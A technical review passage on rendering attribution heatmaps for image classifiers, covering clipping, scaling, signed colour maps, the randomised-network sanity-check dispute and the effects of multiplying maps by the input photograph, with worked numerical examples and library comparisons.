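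The doctors preferred outlines to clipped maps more often than the reverse, even though the outlines missed more features. In 31 of the 36 comparisons where they preferred the clipped map, they gave missed features as a reason. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that the clean-up had removed small features before the program drew the outlines. The doctors didn't have time to compare outlines with unclipped maps directly. They preferred both to the clipped maps by about the same margin, so it's unclear which they would have chosen.

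These ratios are also less certain than the paper's error bars indicate. The same five doctors made all the judgements, two per image, for a total of 174 in one experiment and 102 in the other. But the error bars are calculated as if every judgement were independent. One doctor who strongly disliked cluttered pictures could have shifted the result considerably.

A more basic limitation is that the experiments measured doctors' preferences instead of diagnostic accuracy, which Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge would have been the better measure. A doctor who has just graded a scan may favour the picture that agrees with that grade. In the retinal example, the clipped map also highlighted a notch, which isn't a sign of disease. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest that some makes of camera may have been used more often on patients with certain forms of retinopathy, so the classifier learned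 to use the notch. A doctor would reasonably call that highlight irrelevant, but a developer would need to see it, so tuning the rendering to doctors' preferences could hide faults that the map should reveal.

*Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, a review, describes a study of how explanations affect diagnosis, in which ophthalmologists graded retinopathy with the help of a model's predictions and integrated gradients heatmaps. They were more accurate with both than with predictions alone or no help, but model assistance made them less accurate for patients who didn't have the disease.

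In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, six ophthalmologists graded images first without help, then with the model's prediction and confidence, and then also with up to 12 boxes around the regions with the most evidence. This design can separate the effect of the boxes from that of the prediction. Neither study compared two renderings of the same map, so neither shows whether clipping makes a doctor's diagnosis better or worse.

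### Separate and shared scales

Whichever rule sets the limit, most programs compute it separately for each map, so the brightest colour means only "highest in this map".

In *Evaluating classification and explainability in multimodal petrographic image analysis*, Wood, Karakuş and Eyüpoğlu (2026) studied a classifier that identifies mineral grains in thin slices of rock. They showed maps from five attribution procedures side by side, each scaled from its own minimum to its own maximum. Every panel therefore uses the full range of colours, however weak its values, and they warn readers not to compare intensities between panels. They also blended the Grad-CAM panels with the photograph differently from the others, which is another reason to be cautious when comparing them.

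Strong colours in these panels don't mean that a procedure found the important regions. On 30 other grains, Wood and colleagues analysed a test that removed parts of each image in order of attribution and compared the fall in the model's confidence with the fall after random removal. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they couldn't distinguish any of the five procedures from random order. The test used only the ranking of the regions, so the scaling of the pictures didn't affect it.

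A shared scale applies one limit to several maps. If a second row of six pixels has attributions one tenth the size of those in the six-pixel example, the two rows look identical when scaled separately. With a shared limit of 20, the second row gets the grey values 26, 5, 3, 5, 1 and 0, so it correctly looks much weaker. But the viewer can no longer see its pattern, so a careful author might show it with both separate and shared scaling.

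HistoX puts a list of maps on one scale by using the largest and smallest values in the whole list, so a single outlier in one map would darken all the others, just as pixel A darkens its neighbours. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) computes percentiles over all the values in a set of maps, which makes the scale less sensitive to one extreme pixel. *Visualizing Results*, from the documentation of Zennit, another attribution library, shows how to set the limits by hand and warns that the choice of scale can greatly change how interpretable a heatmap is.

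A shared scale makes sense only if the values have the same unit. Integrated gradients for the probability of a class add up to a difference in probability, so two such maps can share a scale. For example, if a black baseline gives both classes a probability near zero, the maps for classes with probabilities of 0.97 and 0.01 add up to about 0.97 and 0.01. Separate scales would make the two maps look equally strong. Grad-CAM values and attention weights have no common unit, so a shared scale wouldn't have made the panels in the rock study comparable.

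Scaling each map separately is most misleading when all of a map's values are close to zero. If the largest attribution is one millionth, dividing by it still gives that pixel full brightness, and rounding errors can look like a strong explanation. Captum issues a warning when the limit is below 0.00001 but still draws the map. It returns an empty map only when every value is exactly zero.

The warning is shown to the person who runs the program and doesn't appear on the picture. Its cut-off is a fixed number, so the same map can fail to trigger the warning if the model's output is in percent instead of fractions. Captum's optional colour bar doesn't show the map's original strength either, because its values are scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The caption has to give the limit in the original units for a viewer to judge how strong the map is.

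## Signed heatmaps and the dispute over randomised networks

A signed heatmap shows the sign of each attribution by hue and its size by the strength of the colour. To draw one, a program clips and scales the attributions as for a grayscale map, with a limit based on absolute values, but keeps their signs, so the results lie between −1 and +1. It then looks up each result in a diverging colour map.

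With a limit of 4, the six-pixel example looks like this in two common colour maps:

| Pixel | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | +20 | +4 | +2 | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| Clipped and scaled | +1 | +1 | +0.5 | −1 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Blue-white-red | red | red | light red | blue | very light blue | white |
| Red-white-green | green | green | light green | red | very light red | white |

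B and D had the same grey in the absolute map and now have opposite colours of equal strength.

### Limits that give zero a colour

Asymmetric limits shift the neutral colour of a diverging map away from zero. Zennit's documentation demonstrates this error with an artificial ripple pattern whose values run from −0.5 to 1.0. If the program stretches a blue-white-red map from the minimum to the maximum, white falls at +0.25, and zero and small positive values come out light blue. The documentation notes that the attribution then looks mostly negative, although its maximum is twice as far from zero as its minimum.

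Zennit's documentation recommends symmetric limits for signed values, but by default Zennit stretches a blue-white-red map from the minimum value to the maximum. DIANNA, another explanation library, has the same default, although its tutorial on handwritten digits calculates the range from the largest absolute value. Captum and SignXAI use symmetric limits, fixed at −1 and +1.

The error is easy to miss in testing because both kinds of limits give the same picture for some maps, such as the clipped six-pixel row, which already runs from −1 to +1. The error is worst when a map has no negative values. If the attributions run from 0.2 to 1, a stretched map puts white at 0.6 and draws everything below that in blue, as if those pixels counted against the class.

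### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is an attribution method that produces signed maps. According to *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), LRP starts with the class score and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron divides its share, called relevance, among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. Total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, except for what biases and stabilising terms absorb.

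Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 2 and two inputs, which contributed +3 and −1. In the basic rule the inputs receive +3 and −1. The αβ rule handles the two signs separately. It multiplies the neuron's relevance by $\alpha$ and divides the result among the positive contributors, then multiplies the relevance by $-\beta$ and divides that among the negative ones. The condition $\alpha - \beta = 1$ keeps the total at 2:

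| Rule | Input that contributed +3 | Input that contributed −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | +3 | −1 |
| $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ | +2 | 0 |
| $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ | +4 | −2 |

The amount of blue in an LRP heatmap therefore depends partly on a setting of the method. With $\beta = 0$ and a positive class score, the map has no negative values, and so no blue, even if some pixels lowered the score.

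### SHAP's red-blue image plot

The SHAP library draws Shapley values for images in red for pixels that raise the model's output and blue for pixels that lower it. SHAP's *PyTorch Deep Explainer MNIST example* shows four handwritten digits, each in its own row, with one panel for each class from 0 to 9. For ordinary photographs, SHAP's *image plot* example shows only the class with the highest output.

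A copy of the plotting code at Snyk, a software security company, shows the steps. The code sums the attributions across the colour channels, keeping their signs. The colour map runs from minus to plus the 99.9th percentile of the absolute values and is transparent at zero. Underneath is a grey copy of the image at an opacity of 0.15, faint enough not to interfere with the colours. The colour bar keeps the original units.

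The code computes a single limit for all the classes and images in a plot, so a panel with paler colours than its neighbours has weaker attributions. Four digits of 784 pixels with ten panels each give 31,360 values, of which about 31 exceed the limit. But each new plot gets a new limit. In *introduce max_val parameter in image plot*, a proposed change to the library, a user who wanted to follow one image through training complained that the changing scale made the series of pictures meaningless.

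*Exploring SHAP explanations for image classification* quotes the library's explanation of its digit plot. The blank middle is important for the zero, and the missing connection at the top makes the four a four instead of a nine. Blank pixels can have nonzero attributions here because SHAP compares the digit with a set of background images, some of which have ink there. Integrated gradients with a black baseline would give every blank pixel 0, so the gap at the top of the four would have no colour.

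Intel's *Explaining Custom CNN MNIST Classification Using the Attributions Explainer* shows the reverse case, fours that a network mistook for nines. Some of these fours are closed at the top, and the closed part appears red in the panel for "nine".

### Red against green

When a user asks for both signs, Captum draws negative values in red, zero in white and positive values in green. People with the most common forms of colour blindness have trouble telling red from green. Printing in black and white makes the two colours nearly identical for everyone, so the heatmap becomes practically a map of absolute values. The usual conversion to grey weights the red, green and blue channels by 0.299, 0.587 and 0.114, which turns Captum's strongest red into 76 and its strongest green into 75 on a scale of 0 to 255.

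Blue and red stay a little more distinct after the conversion, at 29 and 76, but the blue looks stronger because it is darker. Google Cloud's *Configure feature-based visualization settings* gives pink and green as the default for integrated gradients. The company's reference pages also list red and green, and Google Cloud describes a third option, viridis, as easier for people with colour blindness to see. But viridis runs from blue through green to yellow and has no neutral colour, so it doesn't show where zero is.

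Red marks positive values in SHAP and Zennit but negative values in Captum, so a reader who moves between them needs a colour bar with every heatmap. Zennit stores a heatmap as numbers with a separate list of colours, so a reader can replace poorly chosen colours later without needing the model or the original attributions.

### What a negative value means

A negative attribution means that a pixel lowers one particular output relative to a comparison value, which depends on the method. The plain gradient compares the pixel with a slightly brighter one. Integrated gradients compare it with the baseline, so a different baseline can reverse the sign. In a linear model where a pixel of brightness $x$ adds $2x$ to the score, a pixel with $x = 0.6$ gets an attribution of 2 × 0.6 = +1.2 with a black baseline. With a white baseline, the same pixel gets 2 × (0.6 − 1) = −0.8 and changes from red to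 blue on the heatmap.

The choice of output can also reverse the sign. Suppose a pixel adds 1 to the score for "four" and 3 to the score for "nine". In a map of the score for "four", the pixel is positive. But someone who wants to know why the model chose four over nine needs a map of the difference between the scores:

$$a_i(S_4 - S_9) = a_i(S_4) - a_i(S_9) = 1 - 3 = -2$$

The pixel supports "four" on its own but counts against it in the comparison. This subtraction is valid for gradients, integrated gradients and exact Shapley values, but not for finished Grad-CAM maps, because Grad-CAM has already set the negative values to zero.

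A map of the probability after softmax compares classes too, since its gradient subtracts an average over all of them:

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x_i} = P_c\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} - \sum_k P_k \frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

If "four" has a probability of 0.6 and "nine" has 0.4, and the gradients of their scores at a pixel are 1 and 3, the gradient of the probability of "four" is 0.6 × (1 − 1.8) = −0.48. A heatmap for the score of "four" and one for its probability can therefore show the same pixel of a photograph in opposite colours, even though both are correct.

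### Edge pairs and whole features

Negative values tell a viewer most when they cover a whole feature, such as the gap at the top of a four in the panel for "nine". They tell much less when they alternate with positive values along an edge. Take a tiny model that detects edges in a row of pixels by adding up every increase in brightness from left to right:

$$S = \sum_j \max(0,\ x_{j+1} - x_j)$$

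For a row with brightness 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8, the score is 0.6. The gradients are 0, −1, +1 and 0, so the heatmap has a blue pixel beside a red one. The pair means only that the model responds to the contrast. The blue pixel isn't evidence against the class, just as the negative gradients on a dark ball aren't. In a photograph with many edges, such pairs produce thin red and blue fringes around most objects, and absolute values show the same information more cleanly.

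Adding the signed values over a small patch is one way to tell the two cases apart. The edge pair adds up to 0, while a patch with −4, −3 and −5 adds up to −12. Smoothing the signed map therefore removes edge pairs and leaves whole features visible, but it would also remove real evidence if a supporting feature and an opposing one were close together.

### Maps from networks with random weights

The dispute over keeping the sign began in 2018 with a test of whether attribution maps depend on what a network has learned. In the workshop paper *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of a trained network's output layer with random numbers, then did the same to each layer below in turn until no trained weights remained. They recomputed the maps at each stage. Training teaches a network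 to recognise objects, so a map that barely changes when the weights become random can't reveal much about what the network learned.

They measured the change with Spearman rank correlation, which ranks the pixels of each map by value and compares the two orders. It is 1 if the orders match and about 0 if they are unrelated. From tests on 200 ImageNet photographs and 200 MNIST digits, they concluded that random and trained networks produced visually and numerically similar maps.

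Sundararajan and Taly (2018) disagreed in their workshop paper, *A Note About*. They are two of the three inventors of integrated gradients, and they defended only that method, using MNIST. They blamed the result on two choices by Adebayo and colleagues, who had taken absolute values before comparing the maps and had included pixels whose attribution is always zero because of the baseline.

The six-pixel example shows the effect of absolute values. Suppose randomising the network reverses only the signs of B, C and D, so the row becomes +20, −4, −2, +4, −1 and 0. The rank correlation with the original map is 1 if absolute values are used, because the two maps are then identical, and −0.09 if the signs are kept.

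The zeros matter because nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, and with a black baseline they get 0 from every network. All of these pixels tie for last place in both absolute maps, which produces agreement even if the rest of the order is unrelated. If a share $k$ of the pixels is zero in both maps and the other magnitudes are independent, the expected rank correlation in a large image is

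$$\rho = \frac{3k}{3k + (1-k)^2}$$

This gives 0.86 for $k = 0.5$ and 0.98 for $k = 0.8$. Sundararajan and Taly found the same pattern in a simulation, where two random positive maps had a correlation above 0.8 when half the pixels were zero.

Sundararajan and Taly then repeated the randomisation test on 50 digits. When they left out the black pixels but still took absolute values, the correlation dropped sharply after they randomised the output layer and levelled off at about 0.4. That is roughly chance level for this method, because integrated gradients multiplies by the pixel's brightness, which is the same for both networks. They measured an average correlation of 0.424 between two maps made by multiplying digits by random numbers. When they kept the signs in the randomisation test, the correlation fell to 0.0, even with the black pixels included.

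With separate colours for positive and negative values, the trained network's maps highlighted entire strokes of a digit, while the randomised networks' maps looked disjointed, with parts of an "8" switching from positive to negative. Sundararajan and Taly scaled each picture separately, which hid any change in overall strength, so they printed the sum of the attributions underneath. The sum approached zero as they randomised more layers. A sum near zero doesn't prove that the individual attributions were small, since large values of opposite sign can cancel.

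### The answer in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*

Later that year, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the workshop paper with a longer one, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), which they said addressed these concerns. It reported rank correlations with and without absolute values and showed the maps both ways. On ImageNet, they randomised Inception v3, an image classifier, in 17 steps. The rank correlation of absolute values stayed high for integrated gradients and gradient times input, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several steps. The signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers.

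This result supports Sundararajan and Taly's point about the sign but weakens their point about zeros, because few pixels in a photograph exactly match the baseline. Adebayo and colleagues also applied two measures of image similarity to signed maps, one that compares brightness patterns in small patches and one that compares the directions of edges. By both measures, the maps from trained and randomised networks still resembled each other.

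A short calculation shows how a map can lose its signs and keep its shape. Suppose the class score is a weighted sum of features, $S = \sum_k w_k h_k(x)$, and the output weights $w_k$ become random numbers that are independent, symmetric around zero and have variance $\sigma^2$. The gradient for pixel $i$ is $g_i = \sum_k w_k\, \partial h_k / \partial x_i$. It is now as likely to be positive as negative, but its expected square is

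$$E[g_i^2] = \sigma^2 \sum_k \left(\frac{\partial h_k}{\partial x_i}\right)^2$$

Pixels that strongly affect the features tend to keep large gradients, because the layers that compute those features have not been randomised yet. An absolute-value map shows where the features respond, but the sign of each gradient also depends on how the output layer uses them.

The longer paper was more favourable to integrated gradients than the workshop paper. Adebayo and colleagues now concluded that plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed and that guided backpropagation failed. For integrated gradients and gradient times input, they reported that the maps' visual appearance conflicted with their signed ranking, and warned that visual inspection can't distinguish a trained network from a random one.

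Diverging colours don't fully address that warning. In another test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on digits with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the training set but could only guess on new digits. The signs in the integrated gradients maps changed, but the digit was still clearly visible, and the researchers thought an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate one. For guided backpropagation, the signed map of a "0" still had positive values across most of the digit.

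By this point the two groups agreed that the signed correlation was about zero, but they had not settled whether people would notice scrambled signs in a picture that still has the shape of the object. Neither group tested this on viewers, and Sundararajan and Taly acknowledged that someone needed to. A viewer who sees only one heatmap cannot compare it with one from the trained network, and would have to recognise from the scattered colours alone that something is wrong.

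### Later objections to the test

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued that the images could explain the resemblance. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map for a trained network should highlight the digit, and a random network may also respond mostly to it. The two maps would then match even if the attribution method depended fully on the model.

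To separate these explanations, Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the image. In one, they placed pairs of small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the correct label always came from the first of two groups of classes. The trained network's map highlighted only the espresso, while a random network's map highlighted both pictures. This was true of plain gradients and of guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test. They concluded that the test may be too weak to choose between methods. They didn't examine integrated gradients or the effect of the sign, so their work doesn't help settle the 2018 dispute.

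Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a problem in the opposite direction: a useless map can get an excellent score. The patch-based similarity measure that Adebayo and colleagues used contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C_2$ is a small constant. If the maps are random noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the factor. Noise therefore appears perfectly sensitive to the network's weights. The same reasoning applies to signed rank correlation, because two maps of random signs also have a correlation of about zero. A drop to zero proves that the map changed, but not that the original map was informative.

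They also showed why a good map should partly survive randomisation. They kept the lower layers of VGG-16, an image classifier, and randomised everything above layer 12. The LRP heatmaps still had positive or negative values on faces, a fish's outline and a golf flagstick, and little on a lake or grass. If the lower layers don't respond to the lake, no set of weights above them can make it affect the output, so an accurate map should leave it neutral before and after randomisation. In a separate test that blurred parts of each image, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP predicted the effect of the blurring on the output better than integrated gradients did, although they scored worse on randomisation.

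### Work from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the test, often ignoring the signs of the attributions. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) followed the original procedure with absolute rank correlation. It also used absolute Pearson correlation, which compares values instead of ranks and indicated more similarity. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised only the last three layers of a network and, citing the objections of Binder and colleagues, treated the result as a complementary diagnostic. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) similarly argues that an attribution method has to pass the test to count as an explanation, but that a method that passes can still be uninformative.

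The choice of similarity measure can still decide the result. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) randomised an image classifier that produces its own attribution maps. The maps before and after were almost identical by cosine similarity (0.963), but the rank correlation between their patches was negative, and their top 10% of patches overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would give. Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps without negative values. If two unrelated maps both have values spread evenly between 0.8 and 1.2, their cosine similarity is about 0.99.

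Some of the difference between trained and randomised networks may be lost before the map is drawn. *Playing the Network Backward* compares the paths along which relevance travels back through a network, and this comparison separated trained networks from randomised ones even where their pixel maps looked alike. No choice of colours could recover the difference in those cases, because the maps no longer contain it.

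*GNN-VIEW* (2026), which studies weather models, adds a control that the 2018 dispute lacked. It compares the trained model's map with maps from five randomised models, and compares each map with the input data. If the trained and randomised models' maps both resemble the input, their similarity to each other may come from the data and reveal little about either model. Integrated gradients and gradient times input performed well in these tests, but weather data differ from photographs, so the methods may behave differently on images.

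## Scaled inputs, in which attributions multiply the photograph

A scaled input shows the photograph, dimmed wherever the attribution is weak. The program scales the attributions to lie between 0 and 1, as for a grayscale map, and multiplies each pixel of the photograph by its scaled attribution. Pixels with the highest attribution keep their original colour, and those with none turn black.

In 2017, the inventors of integrated gradients drew their maps by multiplying the photograph by the attributions. *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features*, their post on The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, describes the map as a "(soft) window" over the image. To make the window, they add up the absolute values of each pixel's red, green and blue attributions.

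Scaled inputs let a viewer see what is in the important parts of a photograph without comparing it with a separate map. For example, an Inception network wrongly labelled two photographs "walking stick" and "vacuum cleaner". A viewer couldn't explain the errors from the photographs alone, but could see blurry shapes resembling those objects in the scaled inputs. However, because the shapes come from the photograph, a viewer can't tell how closely the attributions follow the shapes' outlines.

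### Brightness counted twice

The blog post multiplies by the photograph in two separate steps, which are easy to confuse. One is part of the attribution method. With a black baseline, integrated gradients reduces to $a_i = x_i \bar{g}_i$, where $x_i$ is the pixel's brightness and $\bar{g}_i$ is its average gradient. Gradient times input also contains the factor $x_i$.

The other multiplication is part of the rendering, which multiplies the photograph by the finished map. If $L$ is the largest attribution, a grey pixel has this brightness in the picture:

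$$p_i = x_i \cdot \frac{|a_i|}{L} = \frac{x_i^2\,|\bar{g}_i|}{L}$$

The brightness of the photograph therefore counts twice. Take two grey pixels with the same average gradient:

| | Bright pixel | Dark pixel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness in the photograph | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3:1 |
| Average gradient | 10 | 10 | 1:1 |
| Attribution | 9 | 3 | 3:1 |
| Brightness in the scaled input | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9:1 |

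The dark pixel looks almost irrelevant although it has a third of the bright pixel's attribution. The rendering can also reverse the order of the two pixels. If the dark pixel's average gradient were 50, its attribution would be 15, against 9 for the bright pixel, but it would appear with a brightness of 0.3, against 0.54 for the bright pixel.

Clipping reduces the distortion because pixels whose attributions meet or exceed the limit keep their original brightness. With a limit of 3, this would apply to both pixels in the table's example, so their brightness ratio would return to 3:1.

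Saturated colours lose brightness too. Suppose a white pixel and a pure red one have the same average gradient in every channel. The red pixel's green and blue values are zero and add nothing to its attribution, so its total is a third of the white pixel's. If the white pixel appears at full brightness, the red one appears at a third of its full brightness.

### What the linear model justifies

The usual defence of multiplying by the input comes from linear models, where the product $w_i x_i$ is exactly what pixel $i$ adds to the score. The blog post starts from this case, and Smilkov and colleagues give the same reason for showing maps both with and without the multiplication. By this reasoning, the brighter of two pixels with equal gradients is more important, as *Small Language Models for Tabular Data* (2022) puts it.

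For neural networks, *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) proves that gradient times input gives the first-order terms of a Taylor expansion:

$$f(x) \approx f(0) + \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Here $f(0)$ is the output for an input of zeros, often a black image. The approximation can be very poor. For the fireboat photograph, the network's output is 0.999961, but the products add up to only 0.000046. When Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, who introduced integrated gradients, gradually brightened the image from black, the output levelled off at about a fifth of the final brightness, so the gradient at the full photograph is close to zero.

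Scaling hides this failure because it stretches even tiny attributions to full brightness. In the picture for gradient times input, some of the highlighted pixels are below a bridge and seem to have nothing to do with a fireboat. Integrated gradients avoids the problem because it satisfies completeness, so the defence applies better to it.

The defence doesn't cover the second multiplication, because the contributions already include the brightness. In a linear model with no constant term and only the two pixels from the table, each with a weight of 10, the contributions are 9 and 3, which add up to the output, 12. Multiplying them by the photograph again gives 8.1 and 0.9, which add up to only 9.

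Plain gradients are an exception, because their map has no brightness factor until the rendering multiplies it by the photograph. For a greyscale image and a linear model, the unclipped picture then shows $|w_i x_i|$, the size of each pixel's contribution, up to a common scale. A scaled input made from SmoothGrad therefore includes the brightness factor once, while one made from integrated gradients includes it twice, so a difference between the two pictures may come from the photograph.

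The blog post presents the soft window as a convenient way to dim unimportant pixels and doesn't claim that the second multiplication measures anything. It says other visualisations would probably work just as well.

### Black pixels, edges and encodings

A pixel with the value 0 is always black in a scaled input, because its attribution is multiplied by 0. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background. Multiplying the attributions by the input leaves the ball dark, however much the classifier relies on it.

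Changing the baseline solves only part of the problem. With a white baseline, a black pixel with an average gradient of −5 gets an attribution of (0 − 1) × (−5) = +5. But a scaled input multiplies this attribution by the pixel's value of 0, so the pixel stays black. Pixel B in the six-pixel example disappears in the same way despite its attribution of +4.

According to *Small Language Models for Tabular Data*, multiplication should lose little information in images whose pixels are all likely to be non-zero. This assumption is reasonable for a daylight photograph, though dark areas still fade. It fails for MNIST, where most pixels are black.

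Multiplication can also add edges that aren't in the map. Smilkov and colleagues point out that a boundary between black and white in the photograph can produce an edge in the picture even if the attributions on both sides are equal. For example, if a row of pixels has the brightness values 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8 and every attribution is 1, the scaled input is identical to the photograph, with a sharp edge in the middle. If the average gradients are equal instead, the two multiplications increase the contrast from 4:1 to 16:1.

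Which pixels have the value 0 depends on how the program encodes the image. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, compared two networks that classify MNIST digits. One received pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white, and the other received the same digits shifted to run from −1 to 0. To compensate for a shift $m$, they changed only the biases in the first layer:

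$$b_2 = b_1 - w^\top m$$

The two networks have the same weights, outputs and gradients, but gradient times input produced different maps for them. In the shifted encoding, white is 0 and black is −1, so the digit's white strokes get no attribution and only the black background does.

Integrated gradients gave the same map for both networks when the baseline was an image filled with the darkest value in the data, because each input's distance from the baseline didn't change. With a baseline of zeros, the maps differed. Kindermans and colleagues then added a checkerboard pattern to every image and adjusted the biases to compensate. Checkered boxes appeared in the integrated gradients maps with either baseline, although the networks' outputs hadn't changed.

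The rendering may encode the photograph differently from the network. If a photograph has decimal values outside the range 0 to 1, Captum rescales it before multiplying, so that its darkest value becomes 0. Black pixels then disappear from the picture, even if the network represents grey as 0. Suppose a network receives brightness minus 0.5, and the map comes from gradient times input. Two pixels with brightness values of 0.9 and 0.3 and a gradient of 10 have attributions of +4 and −2. If their absolute values are scaled to 1 and 0.5 and multiplied by brightness, the pixels appear at 0.9 and 0.15, a ratio of 6:1. A mid-grey pixel disappears because its attribution is zero.

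### How much comes from the photograph

Adebayo and colleagues tested how much of the product of image and gradient comes from the image. Without a classifier, they multiplied the same image $x$ by two vectors of random numbers, $u$ and $v$, in place of the gradient, and compared $x_i u_i$ with $x_i v_i$. They concluded that the structure of the input dominates the gradient, especially in sparse images such as MNIST digits. This helps explain why objects remained visible in their randomisation tests.

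A short calculation shows how strong the effect can be. If the random numbers follow a standard normal distribution, the expected correlation between the magnitudes of the two products, over a large greyscale image, is

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x)}{\frac{\pi}{2}\,E[x^2] - E[x]^2}$$

For an image whose brightness values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the correlation is 0.30. For a digit with 80% black and 20% white pixels, it is 0.58. Rendering the products as scaled inputs replaces $x$ with $x^2$ in the formula. This raises the correlation for the first image to 0.44 but leaves it unchanged for the digit, because squaring doesn't change 0 or 1. Two maps with nothing in common except the photograph can therefore look more alike as scaled inputs than as grayscale maps.

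Adebayo and colleagues also analysed a linear model with random weights. Its gradient map is white noise, while its integrated gradients map is a noisy copy of the photograph. Their formula for integrated gradients gives half the correct values, which would violate completeness. Scaling the picture removes the factor of one half.

In another comparison, they multiplied a photograph by the output of an edge detector, a program that finds sharp changes in brightness without using a classifier. The result looked strikingly similar to several attribution maps. They compared the pictures only by eye, but the similarity is still a good reason not to judge scaled inputs by how well they outline an object, because this one was made without any model.

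In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (2021), Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues computed integrated gradients with and without the brightness factor while randomising an Inception network's layers from the top down. They compared each map with the original using the patch-based similarity measure that Adebayo and colleagues had used. The similarity was about half as high without the factor, and only the maps without it looked random from the third randomised layer onwards. The signed rank correlation was close to zero in both cases, so the factor preserved the shapes in the image but not the order of the attributions.

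Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend comparing maps with and without the factor. Without it, the map's values no longer add up to the change in output, so that version works better as a check than as a replacement. They didn't study the second multiplication, but its effect is easier to check because a developer can draw the same attributions as a grayscale map without running the classifier again.

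Singla and colleagues argue against multiplying attributions by the input. They write that the multiplication artificially enhances the picture, helps only with images, and makes the map depend on how the input is encoded, as Kindermans and colleagues had shown. When they removed it, they observed "numerous failures" in existing methods. They acknowledge the linear-model defence, and that gradient times input equals the original version of LRP up to a scaling factor.

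Their first objection applies even more strongly to the second multiplication, which the linear model doesn't justify. The claim that only images benefit is less convincing, since people commonly multiply coefficients by feature values in linear models of any kind of data. The failures are hard to interpret without a count or a definition, and a map that looks worse without the factor isn't necessarily less accurate.

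*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) proposes keeping the multiplication by the input and adding a competition between labels. It computes gradient times input for every label and compares the results to remove less relevant pixels. A pixel's brightness is the same for every label, so the comparison at any one pixel depends only on the gradients. The remaining pixels are still multiplied by their brightness, so dark ones still look weak.

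### Fading to black or white

Captum offers two versions of the scaled input. Its "masked_image" option multiplies the photograph by the scaled attributions, so pixels with weak attributions fade to black. Despite its name, this option has no threshold, unlike the masks in the next section. The "alpha_scaling" option uses each scaled attribution as the pixel's opacity, so pixels with weak attributions fade to the colour of the page. On a black page, the result is the same as the masked image. A picture saved with its opacity values therefore looks different in a white document than on a dark slide.

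With only positive values and a limit of 4, the six-pixel example looks like this:

| Pixel | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | +20 | +4 | +2 | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| Brightness in the photograph | 0.8 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Scaled attribution | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fading to black | 0.8 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fading to white | 0.8 | 0 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

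On black, B looks the same as the three pixels with no positive attribution, but on white it stands out most in the row. C is easy to see on black and almost invisible on white. F would be white on a white page whatever its attribution. A grey page hides pixels of the same grey instead.

A pixel with scaled attribution $b_i$ differs from a black page by $b_i x_i$ and from a white one by $b_i(1 - x_i)$, so at equal attribution, darker pixels stand out more on white. The two pixels with equal average gradients and brightness values of 0.9 and 0.3 differ from white by 0.10 and 0.23, so the dark pixel stands out more even though it has only a third of the bright pixel's attribution.

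Viewers can't tell the size of an attribution from either version without the original photograph. On black, a brightness of 0.3 could come from a pixel of 0.3 with an attribution of 1 or a pixel of 0.9 with an attribution of one third. With the photograph alongside, a viewer could in principle recover the attribution by dividing the picture's brightness by the photograph's, except where the photograph is black.

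Neither version can show positive and negative attributions together, because brightness and opacity can't go below zero. Captum stops with an error if a user asks for both signs. By default it shows absolute values, which would draw D in the example above at its full brightness of 0.6, as if D supported the class. The soft window of 2017 also used absolute values, so a brightly lit part of the fireboat photograph could have counted against "fireboat".

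A user can make separate pictures for positive and negative values, but Captum then calculates a separate limit for each. With its default clipping, the limit for the six-pixel example is 20 in the positive picture and 4 in the negative one. As a result, B gets an opacity of 0.2 and D gets 1, even though their attributions are equal in size.

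## Masks that show only the regions above a threshold

A mask shows the photograph where the attribution passes a threshold and blacks out, greys out, dims or blurs the rest. The kept pixels look exactly as they do in the photograph, whereas a scaled input darkens pixels according to their attribution. The viewer can see the kept regions clearly, but not which parts of them have higher attribution.

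### Blur, threshold and surround

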